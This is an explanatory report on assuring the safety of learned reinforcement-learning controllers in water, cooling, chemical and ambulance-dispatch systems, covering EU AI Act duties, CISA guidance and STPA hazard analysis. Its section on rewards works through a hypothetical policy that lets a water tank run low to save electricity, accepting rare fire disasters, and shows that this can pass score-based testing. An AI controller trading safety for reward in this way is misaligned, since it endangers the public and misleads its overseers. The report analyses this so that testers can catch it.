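# Safety assurance for learned controllers in critical infrastructure and emergency operations

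## What learned controllers are and why ordinary safety evidence does not fit them

A learned controller is a decision system whose behaviour comes from training, not from rules that an engineer wrote. It might set the speed of a water pump, run the fans that cool a server room, or recommend where an idle ambulance should wait for the next call. Many such controllers come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn a higher score. Safety assurance is the planned work that gives people justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. Engineers have long done this for conventional software, nearly always by starting with a written specification of what the program must do and checking the code against it, but training replaces most of that specification with a score.

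### How training produces a controller

Suppose a controller sets the speed of a pump that fills a town's drinking water tank. Reinforcement learning describes this job with four terms. The *state* is what the controller observes at each step, such as the tank level, the hour and the price of electricity. The *action* is what it sets, here the pump speed. The *reward* is a number returned after each step, which is higher if the pump used little power and lower if the tank moved towards empty or overflowing. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, a calculation that depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

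Research systems have the same parts on a larger scale. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023), one version of the controller receives the levels of six tanks and another receives 103 measurements. The action is six numbers, one for each control station. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) uses data from a real water facility and a reward that subtracts points for poor tank levels and for switching pumps.

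Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and E is the average over random events, such as a hot evening when the whole town waters its lawns. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so it determines how far ahead the policy effectively plans. If the controller acts every 15 minutes and γ is 0.99, the reward a day ahead has 38% of the weight of the reward now, and the reward a week ahead has about 0.1%. Wear that shows up months later therefore has almost no effect on the sum unless the designers add an immediate penalty for it, such as one on each pump switch.

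The policy is useless at first. The training algorithm runs it, adjusts its weights slightly based on the rewards, and repeats. It also occasionally takes a random action, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020), because otherwise it might never find anything better than its early behavior. No water company would allow this on a live supply, so training usually happens in a simulator, whose differences from the real plant are another source of error. The alternative is offline RL, which learns from logs of past operation.

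### A cooling plant and an ambulance fleet

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained their controller offline because they considered simulators of server rooms costly and too unrealistic. The controller ran in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China. It received roughly 80 measurements every two to five minutes and set a fan speed and a valve opening for each cooling unit, or 22 numbers for a room with 11 units. The reward subtracted the cube of each fan speed, because a fan's power draw grows with the cube of its speed. It also subtracted a penalty that rose as the temperature of the air reaching the servers approached and exceeded a limit.

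The data centre's operator first put the controller in charge of 4 of the 11 units, then 6, then all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, it improved the cooling system's energy efficiency by 14% to 21% compared with the conventional controllers, and temperatures stayed within the limit throughout. That is a better record than most learned controllers have, but 2,000 hours without a breach only rules out, at 95% confidence, a breach rate above about one in 670 hours, or roughly one a month.

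*Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) describes a learned policy for controlling an ambulance fleet to minimise mean response time. The policy chooses which ambulance to send to a call and, after the crew has treated the patient, whether to send the vehicle directly to a queued request or to one of several waiting locations. Sending the nearest ambulance can leave a district without cover, and whether that matters depends on future calls.

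Operators can check the cooling plant's temperature limit with a thermometer, a conventional controller is in reserve, and the air takes some time to warm. The ambulance fleet has no single gauge like the thermometer. If the control centre switches the policy off, calls keep coming and somebody still has to decide where the ambulances go.

### Who acts, and whether learning continues

How much harm a policy can do depends on how much control a person has over its output. The policy may advise a person who makes the decision, act under the supervision of a person who can stop it, or act alone, with nobody in a position to intervene before its action takes effect. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI in a similar way, from assistance through human–AI teaming to advanced automation, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning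 Certification*.

One controller in Japan has moved from advising operators to controlling equipment directly. At an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust two valves on a purification tower about every 15 minutes. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the company trained a policy on a simulator, and for six months operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. In January 2022 the policy began controlling the valves directly and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover. It has now been in routine service for more than four years. It operates within rule-based limits, the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch it off. The account comes from ENEOS Materials itself, at a conference hosted by the control-system maker Yokogawa, which also sponsored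 the coverage.

Other live systems also place a learned layer on top of conventional controls. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several RL agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and that they are connected to the existing control system in a way that keeps its safety functions. The company reports initial reductions of 10% to 15% in the use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gas. In building cooling, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments that DeepMind, Google and the equipment firm Trane ran at two sites. The learned policy only set targets for existing controllers to track, and it handed control back when none of its available actions was safe. Lists of successes often include Google's own data centres, but *A Survey of Reinforcement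 Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count them as confirmed RL without a public primary source.

Emergency services are at an earlier stage. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 professionals who responded wanted it to start with routine tasks such as call transcription and translation, which are very different from positioning ambulances.

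Policies also differ in whether they keep changing once in use. Developers can freeze the weights beforehand, so that the network in the plant is the one they tested, or let it keep learning from live operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls these "learned" and "learning" systems respectively and will limit its first approvals to learned systems, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. In the water industry, RLCore, which took its product to a waterworks conference in June 2026, already advertises systems that learn continuously during live operation, after what WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes as a warm-up on the plant's historical data.

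A controller that keeps learning can adapt as pumps wear and towns grow, but test results describe only the weights that were tested. If the weights change every night, Monday's results may not hold on Tuesday. Freezing the weights mostly postpones this problem, because a revised model needs its own evidence. ENEOS installed a revised model in April 2022, only weeks after the 35-day run.

### The vocabulary of safety

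*Harm* is injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a nearly empty tank on the evening of a large fire. *Risk* combines how often the harm occurs with how severe it is. No system has zero risk, so the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to work out that level together.

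An *integrity level* sets how rigorous the evidence must be, based on how bad a failure would be. Industrial standards commonly number the levels from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, while aviation uses letters, with A the strictest. The *operating domain* is the stated range of conditions in which the controller is supposed to work, such as demand within certain bounds, all level sensors working, and no burst main. A *safe state* is a condition that people can put the system into and leave it in without harm. A closed valve on a gas line is often a safe state, but a stopped pump is safe only until the tank it fills runs dry.

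*Verification* checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and *validation* checks that those requirements are right for the real use. If a controller must keep a water tank at least 30% full, verification checks whether it does, and validation checks whether 30% is enough water for the fire brigade in August. If 30% is too little, the hydrants can run dry even though the controller passed verification.

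### Where conventional software assurance loses its grip

Safety engineers traditionally follow a V-shaped process. They write requirements for the whole system, split them until each corresponds to a few lines of code, and then test progressively larger parts until they reach the whole system again. A rule such as "if the level falls below 30%, start the second pump" has a written requirement, code that implements it and a test. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics firm, identify several points at which machine learning breaks the links between requirements, code and tests.

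The first problem is that the safety requirement is no longer a strict rule. In the data-centre reward, the temperature limit is only a weighted penalty, so a policy can score higher by running slightly too warm if this saves enough fan power. Whether it does so depends on the coefficients, the data and the course of training, not just on whether the designers chose a sensible reward. When Zhan and colleagues compared methods on a small test rig with 22 servers, two rival learning methods kept energy use low but did badly at holding the temperature limit. *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling* describes the same weakness in water networks, where RL controllers can break tank limits in use even though their training took those limits into account. It also notes that if the safe minimum level changes with the season, an engineer can edit one number in a conventional program, but a learned policy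 may need retraining.

Learned controllers also lack traceability. In conventional safety-critical software, a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to the reason it exists, which is how reviewers find functions that nobody asked for. A network with 80 inputs, 22 outputs and a single middle layer of 256 units, small by current standards, has about 26,000 weights. No subset of them implements the temperature limit. Each weight is the result of the whole training process, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time has nothing to approve or reject.

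 Training shaped all of them together, and reading them one at a time gives a reviewer nothing to approve or reject.

Test coverage is the most striking example of safety evidence that does not fit learned controllers. Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests have run. If no test lets the tank fall below 30%, the branch that starts the second pump never runs, the coverage figure shows a gap, and somebody writes the missing test. A neural network has no such branches. It applies the same multiplications and additions to every input, so a test with a full tank on a quiet morning runs the same code as a test with an empty tank during a fire. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

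Counting situations instead of code makes sense, but it is hard to do. Even if each of the 80 cooling measurements could only be "high" or "low", there would be about 10²⁴ combinations. Most are physically impossible, but nobody has a list of which ones. The National Academies add that developers often train on data collected for another purpose, so the limits of its coverage are unclear, and that inputs outside those limits are hard to recognise with current methods.

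Some conventional safety evidence still applies to learned controllers. A frozen network performs ordinary arithmetic, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Engineers can repeat a test and expect the same answer, and they can assure the sensors, valves and surrounding software in the usual way. Aviation's proposed remedy for the gap in assuring the learned part, called learning assurance, tries to fill it with evidence about the data and the training process.

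### What reinforcement learning adds

Much of the work on assuring machine learning is designed for supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, such as photographs that experts have labelled. Testers hold back some of the labelled examples and count the network's mistakes on them. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples and no known answers.

Recorded examples stop being representative because a policy's own actions determine which situations it meets. Suppose the town's operators always kept the tank above 60%, and a new policy lets it sink to 35% each evening to wait for cheap night-time power. The policy now spends hours in conditions that the operators' logs barely contain, and a test on those logs would mostly examine it in conditions it no longer meets. Zhan and colleagues faced this problem in training. Their logs came from conventional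 controllers and covered a narrow range of behaviour. Outside that range, an RL algorithm tends to overestimate future reward, and the errors build up as training proceeds. The researchers had to add terms that held the policy close to the recorded actions and to a basic symmetry of physics.

Nobody can say what the one correct pump speed is at three in the morning with the tank at 62%, so a controller's choice cannot simply be marked right or wrong. Experienced operators are an imperfect guide. During the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, several of them telephoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The tower stayed within specification. A move that surprises an expert may be a fault or an improvement, and the move alone does not show which. Where a good model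 of the process exists, a conventional optimiser can supply a benchmark, though the benchmark is only as good as the model and the objective behind it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* uses such a benchmark in training, penalising the policy if it ends up with less than 98% of the value that a standard search method finds.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) concludes that assessors should judge whole sequences of steps, because safe behaviour is hard to define for a single state and action. In its example, a simulated delivery vehicle must spend no longer than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, so whether the next step breaks that rule depends on all the steps before it. The paper also warns against inferring much from the reward, which shows whether the policy is still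 learning but little about how it behaves. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) notes that general checklists for AI safety do not specifically address reinforcement learning, so they offer limited help.

For ambulances, the relevant sequence might be a whole night of dispatches. If a patient in an outlying district waits 20 minutes, the cause may be a decision three hours earlier that looked sensible at the time, or bad luck that no policy could have avoided. To tell which, an assessor would want to replay the same night with different decisions, but a real night can't be repeated.

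## What law and official guidance require before use

From 2 December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require evidence of safety before anyone sells or starts to use certain learned controllers. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Other official documents are only advisory, including the principles for using AI in industrial plants that nine government agencies from seven countries published in December 2025.

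The Act splits duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A water company that buys a pump controller is a deployer, and one that trains a controller for its own plant is both.

### When a plant controller counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 2 covers AI intended as a "safety component" in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. A controller in a water network is therefore high-risk only if it is a safety component. The EU rewrote the definition of "safety component" in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

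Under the new wording, a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Union also added two paragraphs to Article 6 that affect learned controllers. Paragraph 1a excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience, but paragraph 1b still covers any such system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

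The controller that fills a town's water tank could fall under either paragraph. Its designers want to save electricity, which points to 1a. But if it fails and the tank runs dry during a fire, people may die, which points to 1b. The answer probably depends on what else would keep a bad pump setting from emptying the tank. If a separate level switch starts a second pump regardless of the neural network's output, a failure of the network alone would not endanger anyone.

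The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define safety components more narrowly, as those that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting dangerous conditions, preventing an unsafe start or triggering a safe stop. Software that only optimises cost or efficiency does not qualify. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm anyway.

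The draft's examples from electricity supply don't make clear why some systems are high-risk and others are not. AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown is high-risk. AI that predicts an outage and warns the control centre, where an operator can then switch loads, is not high-risk, because the Commission regards it as one precaution among several. A tool that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes is also not high-risk, because the Commission says there is no direct link between the tool and the harm, although it concedes that the tool's errors can affect grid stability and cause supply malfunctions.

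That reasoning is hard to reconcile with paragraph 1b, where the only test is whether a failure would endanger health and safety. The draft dates from May 2026, two months before the EU adopted the new wording, so the final version may differ. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports that the European Commission planned to adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026. Even once adopted, they will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to a companion document, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

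On the Commission's reading, most industrial controllers now in service would probably not be high-risk if they ran in the EU. Data centres count as critical digital infrastructure, but the draft's example of a safety component there is a system that controls fire alarms. The cooling policy that Zhan and colleagues tested instead saves energy, and conventional controllers can take over from it. Gas treatment counts as part of gas supply, so the agents at the Fadhili gas plant would be in a listed sector, but they also leave the safety functions to the existing control system. Point 2 does not cover chemical production, as at Yokkaichi.

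This gives operators a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep protection separate from the learned controller. It also means that the learned controller in a well-protected plant may never fall under the Act's high-risk duties, in which case no one outside the company would have to ask for evidence about it.

Whether a system is high-risk also depends on who uses it. The Commission reads point 2 as covering only operators that a member state has formally identified as critical under a 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities. The same pump controller could therefore be high-risk in one town but not in the next. A vendor may not know whether a customer has been identified as critical, because operators do not have to disclose their status. The Commission says vendors can build to the high-risk standard anyway, and critical operators can demand it in their contracts.

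The Commission excludes safety components in nuclear energy production from point 2 because the directive leaves nuclear matters to separate treaties and laws. AI in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant could still be high-risk.

### Ambulances and relief supplies

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, and AI intended to "dispatch, or to establish priority in the dispatching of" first responders such as police, firefighters and medical aid. It also covers systems for emergency patient triage. Neither the safety-component test nor the condition about critical operators applies here, so a policy that chooses which ambulance to send is high-risk even if a conventional method is available as a backup.

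The European Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III of the EU AI Act, so having a dispatcher approve each choice does not take a system outside the annex. The Act exempts some systems within the listed uses, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but adding a human reviewer is not enough to qualify.

The draft applies this to wildfires. A system that predicts how a fire will spread and clearly recommends where to send staff is high-risk, even though people make the final decision. A system that interprets weather data before a likely emergency, to help decide which firefighters to pre-position first, falls within point 5(d) but is exempt as preparatory, because human analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. General forecasting of floods or fires, with no link to dispatch, falls outside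 point 5(d). A policy that tells each idle ambulance where to wait looks more like the recommendation system than the weather tool, so its provider would be unwise to count on the exemption. Software that only transcribes emergency calls also falls outside point 5(d), so one of the routine tasks that Carey's American respondents wanted to start with would not be high-risk in Europe.

A system that decides how many pallets of water and blankets each shelter gets after a flood, but dispatches no responders, is a harder case. None of the Commission's examples for emergency services or public benefits describes such a system, so it has to be judged by the general wording.

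Point 5(d) applies only to "emergency first response services", and national law largely decides which organisations those are. The Commission points to a definition in EU telecoms law that refers to immediate and rapid assistance, for instance where there is a direct risk to life. It says the term may also cover organisations that carry out search, rescue and evacuation. A lorry that restocks a shelter on the fifth day does not fit this description well. However, the Commission also places a weather tool within point 5(d), before exempting it. The tool helps to prioritise "flood prevention devices" as well as firefighters, which supports a wider reading in which equipment can count when it is part of an emergency service's response.

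Point 5(a) could also apply. It covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide whether a person is eligible for essential public assistance, or to grant or withdraw it. The Commission's draft includes systems that rank people for scarce help, such as hours of home care. It does not list emergency relief among the benefits, but a system that ranked flooded households for emergency housing or cash would be close to those examples. A system that divides pallets between shelters is different because it does not evaluate individuals.

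Allocating supplies between places is probably outside the high-risk class, unless national law treats the relief agency as a first response service. Ranking people for aid from a public authority is probably inside it. This boundary does not follow the amount of harm at stake, since sending insulin to the wrong shelter can kill people just as a late ambulance can. An agency that buys an allocation system will probably have to write its own evidence requirements into the contract.

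### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems under Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI embedded as a safety component in products that EU product-safety law already covers (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance.

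According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, an Annex III system that is on the market before December 2027 comes under the duties only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A private water company could therefore install a controller in November 2027 and run it indefinitely without meeting the requirements, as long as nobody substantially modified it. Retraining the network might count as a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a public ambulance service, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

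Orrick notes that most of the AI Act does not apply directly to AI in machinery, because the Omnibus moved machinery into Section B of Annex I. The Commission can instead write the relevant AI requirements into the machinery regulation. EASA's rulemaking covers AI in aviation separately.

### What the provider must do

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before sale or first use, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has set in advance. For the pump controller, a threshold might limit the chance that the tank falls below 30% in any given year. The Act sets no figure, so the strictness of the test depends heavily on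 what the provider chooses.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data sets to meet quality criteria, but a policy trained in a simulator has no fixed data set to check. To meet the article's purpose, a provider would have to show that the simulator resembles the plant.

Under Article 15, the system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep it throughout its lifetime. Accuracy is an awkward measure for a pump controller, which has no known correct answers to match. Robustness fits better because it includes coping with faults inside the system and in its surroundings, such as a level sensor stuck at one reading. The article gives backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. If the system continues to learn in use, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

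Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but leaves much of what the logs contain to the provider. To reconstruct an incident in an ambulance control room, an investigator would need at least the inputs the controller received, its recommendations, the dispatcher's actions, and the version of the weights in use.

Article 14, given in its amended form on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use it, to override or reverse what it does, and to interrupt it. The article also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely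 too much on a machine's output. A provider can meet these requirements on paper without showing that a tired operator would intervene in time.

The last of these powers is hard to apply to emergency services. Article 14 calls for a "stop" button, or a similar procedure, that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", but an ambulance fleet has no such state. For dispatch, the only sensible reading is that stopping the policy must hand over to another dispatching method that is ready at that moment, with staff who know how to use it. This requirement is not explicit in the article, so a provider could satisfy the literal wording with a button that leaves the control room with a blank screen.

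### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Its opening paragraphs, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, require deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters as much as training. The Yokkaichi operators who asked a manager whether they could stop the AI evidently did not feel free to act on their own.

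According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), deployers must also monitor the system and, if it presents a risk, inform the relevant parties and suspend its use. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and that public bodies must meet registration requirements.

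Because of the duty to suspend, a dispatch centre would have to keep its manual procedure in working order for as long as it used the new one. If it let the manual procedure lapse, obeying the law could be more dangerous than carrying on with a faulty policy.

### Advice from CISA and its partners

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. It imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law. An American utility's binding duties come from legislation and its regulators' rules.

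The agencies first ask operators to consider whether an established method would do instead of AI. If operators go ahead with AI, they should begin testing on infrastructure built for the purpose, where crude simulations allow quick changes. They should then move to more realistic systems that are still separate from production, including hardware in the loop, in which real control equipment runs against a simulated plant. The AI should enter production only after these tests, and testing should continue there. At ENEOS, the operators' review of recommendations was a useful extra stage between simulator and direct control.

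CISA and its partners set no pass mark for any of these stages, so an operator could run the sequence in a week or in two years and claim to have followed the advice. The agencies also acknowledge that current AI standards are mostly aimed at office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards of industrial plants.

The agencies tell operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Taken strictly, this would rule out much of what learned controllers already do. The cooling policy in the Chinese data centre, for example, changed its settings too often for anyone to consider each change carefully. Where AI is actively changing control logic, the guidance allows a more workable approach, in which safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state can determine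 when a person must step in.

Operators should also set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety limit. According to the section on failsafes, AI should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. Operators should add the new ways in which the AI can fail, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to their existing safety and incident procedures. This suits emergency dispatch better than a stop button does, because dispatch has to continue when the AI fails.

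The agencies' advice on network design fits advisory systems better than controllers. They prefer that the plant push data out to the AI and give it no persistent access back in, so that an intruder cannot use the AI to get into the plant. A learned controller that sets pump speeds has to send commands to the plant, so it would have to run inside the plant's network, or the operator would have to accept and guard an extra way in.

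In the document's list of risks, CISA and its partners separately warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can produce plausible but false information. A small policy trained only to set pump speeds does not invent text, but in the same passage CISA and its partners also doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently.

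### The demands side by side

The Act's column applies only to high-risk systems, and only from the dates above.

| Demand | EU AI Act (binding) | CISA and partners (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The provider tests before sale or first use, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. | The operator starts on test infrastructure, moves up to hardware in the loop, and continues testing in production. |
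| Monitoring | The deployer monitors the system and suspends its use if it presents a risk. | The operator monitors inputs and outputs and watches for drift from safe operating bounds. |
| Override | The provider designs the system so that people can disregard, reverse or interrupt it. The deployer assigns competent staff with the authority to do so. | The operator limits active control without a human in the loop and adds points at which a person can intervene. |
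| Fallback | A stop procedure brings the system to a safe state. Backup plans are one way to achieve robustness. | The operator sets thresholds for reverting to conventional or manual control and plans how to bypass or replace the AI. |
| Records | The system logs events automatically, and the deployer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months. | The operator logs inputs, outputs and times, under an identity that distinguishes the AI from other users. |

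## From hazards to a safety argument

The AI Act requires a provider to test a high-risk controller against thresholds but leaves the provider to choose them. To choose sensibly, the provider has to work backwards from the harm it wants to prevent. One method is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides into four steps: engineers name the losses to prevent, map who controls what, list the control actions that could lead to those losses, and work out why each might happen. Many older methods focus on parts that break, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. This matters here because a neural network can set a disastrous pump speed without anything having failed.

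### STPA on the pump controller

For the town's water tank, the company might list three losses: people die or are hurt, homes and the hospital go without water, and flooding or a wrecked pump costs money. It then lists the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. These could be a tank below 30% (H1), an overflowing tank (H2) and a pump running outside its manufacturer's limits (H3). The list excludes a large fire, because the company cannot control it, and a broken level sensor, because it is a possible cause of a hazard. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, so H1 becomes "the tank must hold at least 30%".

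The second step is to draw a diagram of control and feedback. Here the learned controller sets the pump speed, the plant's sensors send readings back to it, and operators can switch the controller off. Even a diagram this simple can expose a gap, such as the lack of a signal to the controller confirming that the pump started. Without that signal, a tripped breaker will go unnoticed until the level drops.

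In the third step, engineers ask how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways and state that there are no others.

| Type | Example for the pump controller | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller leaves the pump off while the tank is low and falling. | H1 |
| Given when harmful | The controller runs the pump while the tank is full. | H2 |
| Wrong timing | The controller starts the pump an hour after a fire has begun to drain the tank. | H1 |
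| Wrong duration | The controller stops the pump when cheap night-time power ends, before the tank holds enough for the morning. | H1 |

Each entry needs a context, because running the pump is harmful only in some conditions. The context has to be the real state of the plant, whatever the sensors report. The four types may be exhaustive, but no list of contexts is. For example, an analyst might not think to include a fire on the night when workers flush the mains.

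Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to record an unsafe action even if a safeguard would catch it, because the safeguard may fail. The European Commission's draft guidelines allow a company to take a backup system into account when deciding whether its controller is high-risk. A company that did only what the law required could therefore skip the analysis because of a backup that nobody had examined.

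In the fourth step, the engineers look for causes. The level sensor may have stuck at 80%, the policy may be waiting for cheap electricity, or an operator may have switched to manual control and forgotten to switch back. From these causes the engineers derive testable requirements, using figures from the plant. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 cubic metres, the pump delivers 150 an hour, and a large fire raises the outflow to 200 an hour for two hours. The tank then loses 100 cubic metres, or 10% of its capacity, even with the pump running throughout. To stay above 30%, it must hold at least 40% when the fire starts. The engineers can therefore require the controller to keep the tank at 40% or more in normal operation, even with one level sensor stuck, and a tester can check this on any simulated evening.

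### RL-STPA and the drone

Engineers can read a conventional controller's program to find out why it might act unsafely. For a learned controller, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) use experiments instead in *RL-STPA*. Their example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They trained one policy for the whole flight, then split the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing to test each part separately.

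Testers then run the policy under a grid of disturbances. They add noise to the sensors, block up to half the field of view, delay the motors' response by up to five time steps, or add wind of up to 40 miles an hour. They use the results to adjust the reward and the training conditions, or to limit where the drone may fly.

The published results cover only obstacle avoidance. In still air the drone passed a single tree in all 20 runs, but it broke the minimum separation, a stated safety constraint. A test that counted only successful flights would have missed this violation. The success rate fell to 55% in a wind of 9 metres per second and to 40% at 18. The team's earlier slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (2025), report that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. They also list the separation as maintained in the baseline condition,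 which contradicts the later paper.

Senczyszyn and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. The drone's success rate at that wind speed was 95%, or one failure in 20. Even 20 successes in 20 runs would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 14%.

They caution that the method cannot guarantee finding every way a loss could occur and may miss rare cases. It finds correlations between conditions and failures but does not explain why the network acted as it did. It also depends on experts to choose the subtasks and on a simulator that resembles the world.

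A pump controller's day divides naturally into the night refill, the morning peak and the evening peak, with fires and sensor failures as extra cases. Testing each period separately can miss problems, because the water left at the end of one period is the starting point for the next. If testers start the evening fire with a full tank, they won't notice that a policy routinely reaches the evening with the tank at 35%.

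### How a reward can hide a rare disaster

A policy may let the tank run low simply because doing so earns more reward overall. For example, a cautious policy for a town might keep the tank above 60% and use €100 of electricity a day. A thrifty policy for the same town might let the level fall to 35% each evening, refill the tank at night and use €92. On one evening in 2,000, a large fire breaks out while the tank is low under the thrifty policy, and the level falls to 25%, below what the fire brigade needs.

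The designers subtract one point for each euro and 10,000 points for such an evening. The cautious policy averages −100 points a day. The thrifty one averages −92 for electricity and −5 for fires, or −97 in total, so training selects it. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, since it found the better policy by the measure it was given.

Testers who look only at the score will probably miss the problem. The thrifty policy has an 83% chance of completing a simulated year without a bad evening, in which case it looks €8 a day better with no drawback. Over ten years in the town, it has an 84% chance of at least one bad evening.

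Raising the penalty for a bad evening above 16,000 points makes the cautious policy score higher, but only if the simulator has the right number of fires. If the simulator has half as many fires as the town, the thrifty policy scores higher even with a penalty of 20,000 points. If the simulator has no fires, the penalty has no effect, however large it is.

The thrifty policy violates the requirement from the STPA exercise on its first ordinary evening, because 35% is below the 40% minimum. Testers can therefore detect the problem before there is a fire. This is the main practical reason to derive requirements from hazards separately from the reward, and to have someone other than the reward's designer check them.

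### Limits on the average and limits on every step

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often take safety out of the reward and make it a constraint on the policy. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven versions, which differ in how much harm they permit. Let the cost c at step t be 1 if the tank is below 30% and 0 otherwise, with a step every 15 minutes. Leaving out discounting, a limit on the expected cost over a day is

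$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} c_t\right] \le \xi$$

where ξ is the allowed average. Suppose the thrifty policy's rare bad evening keeps the tank below 30% for three hours, or 12 steps. One such evening in 2,000 gives an average of 0.006 bad steps a day. If the company allows one bad step per 100 days, or 0.01 a day, the policy passes, because all the good evenings pay for the bad one.

A chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the day:

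$$\mathbb{P}\left[c_t = 1 \text{ for some } t\right] \le \delta$$

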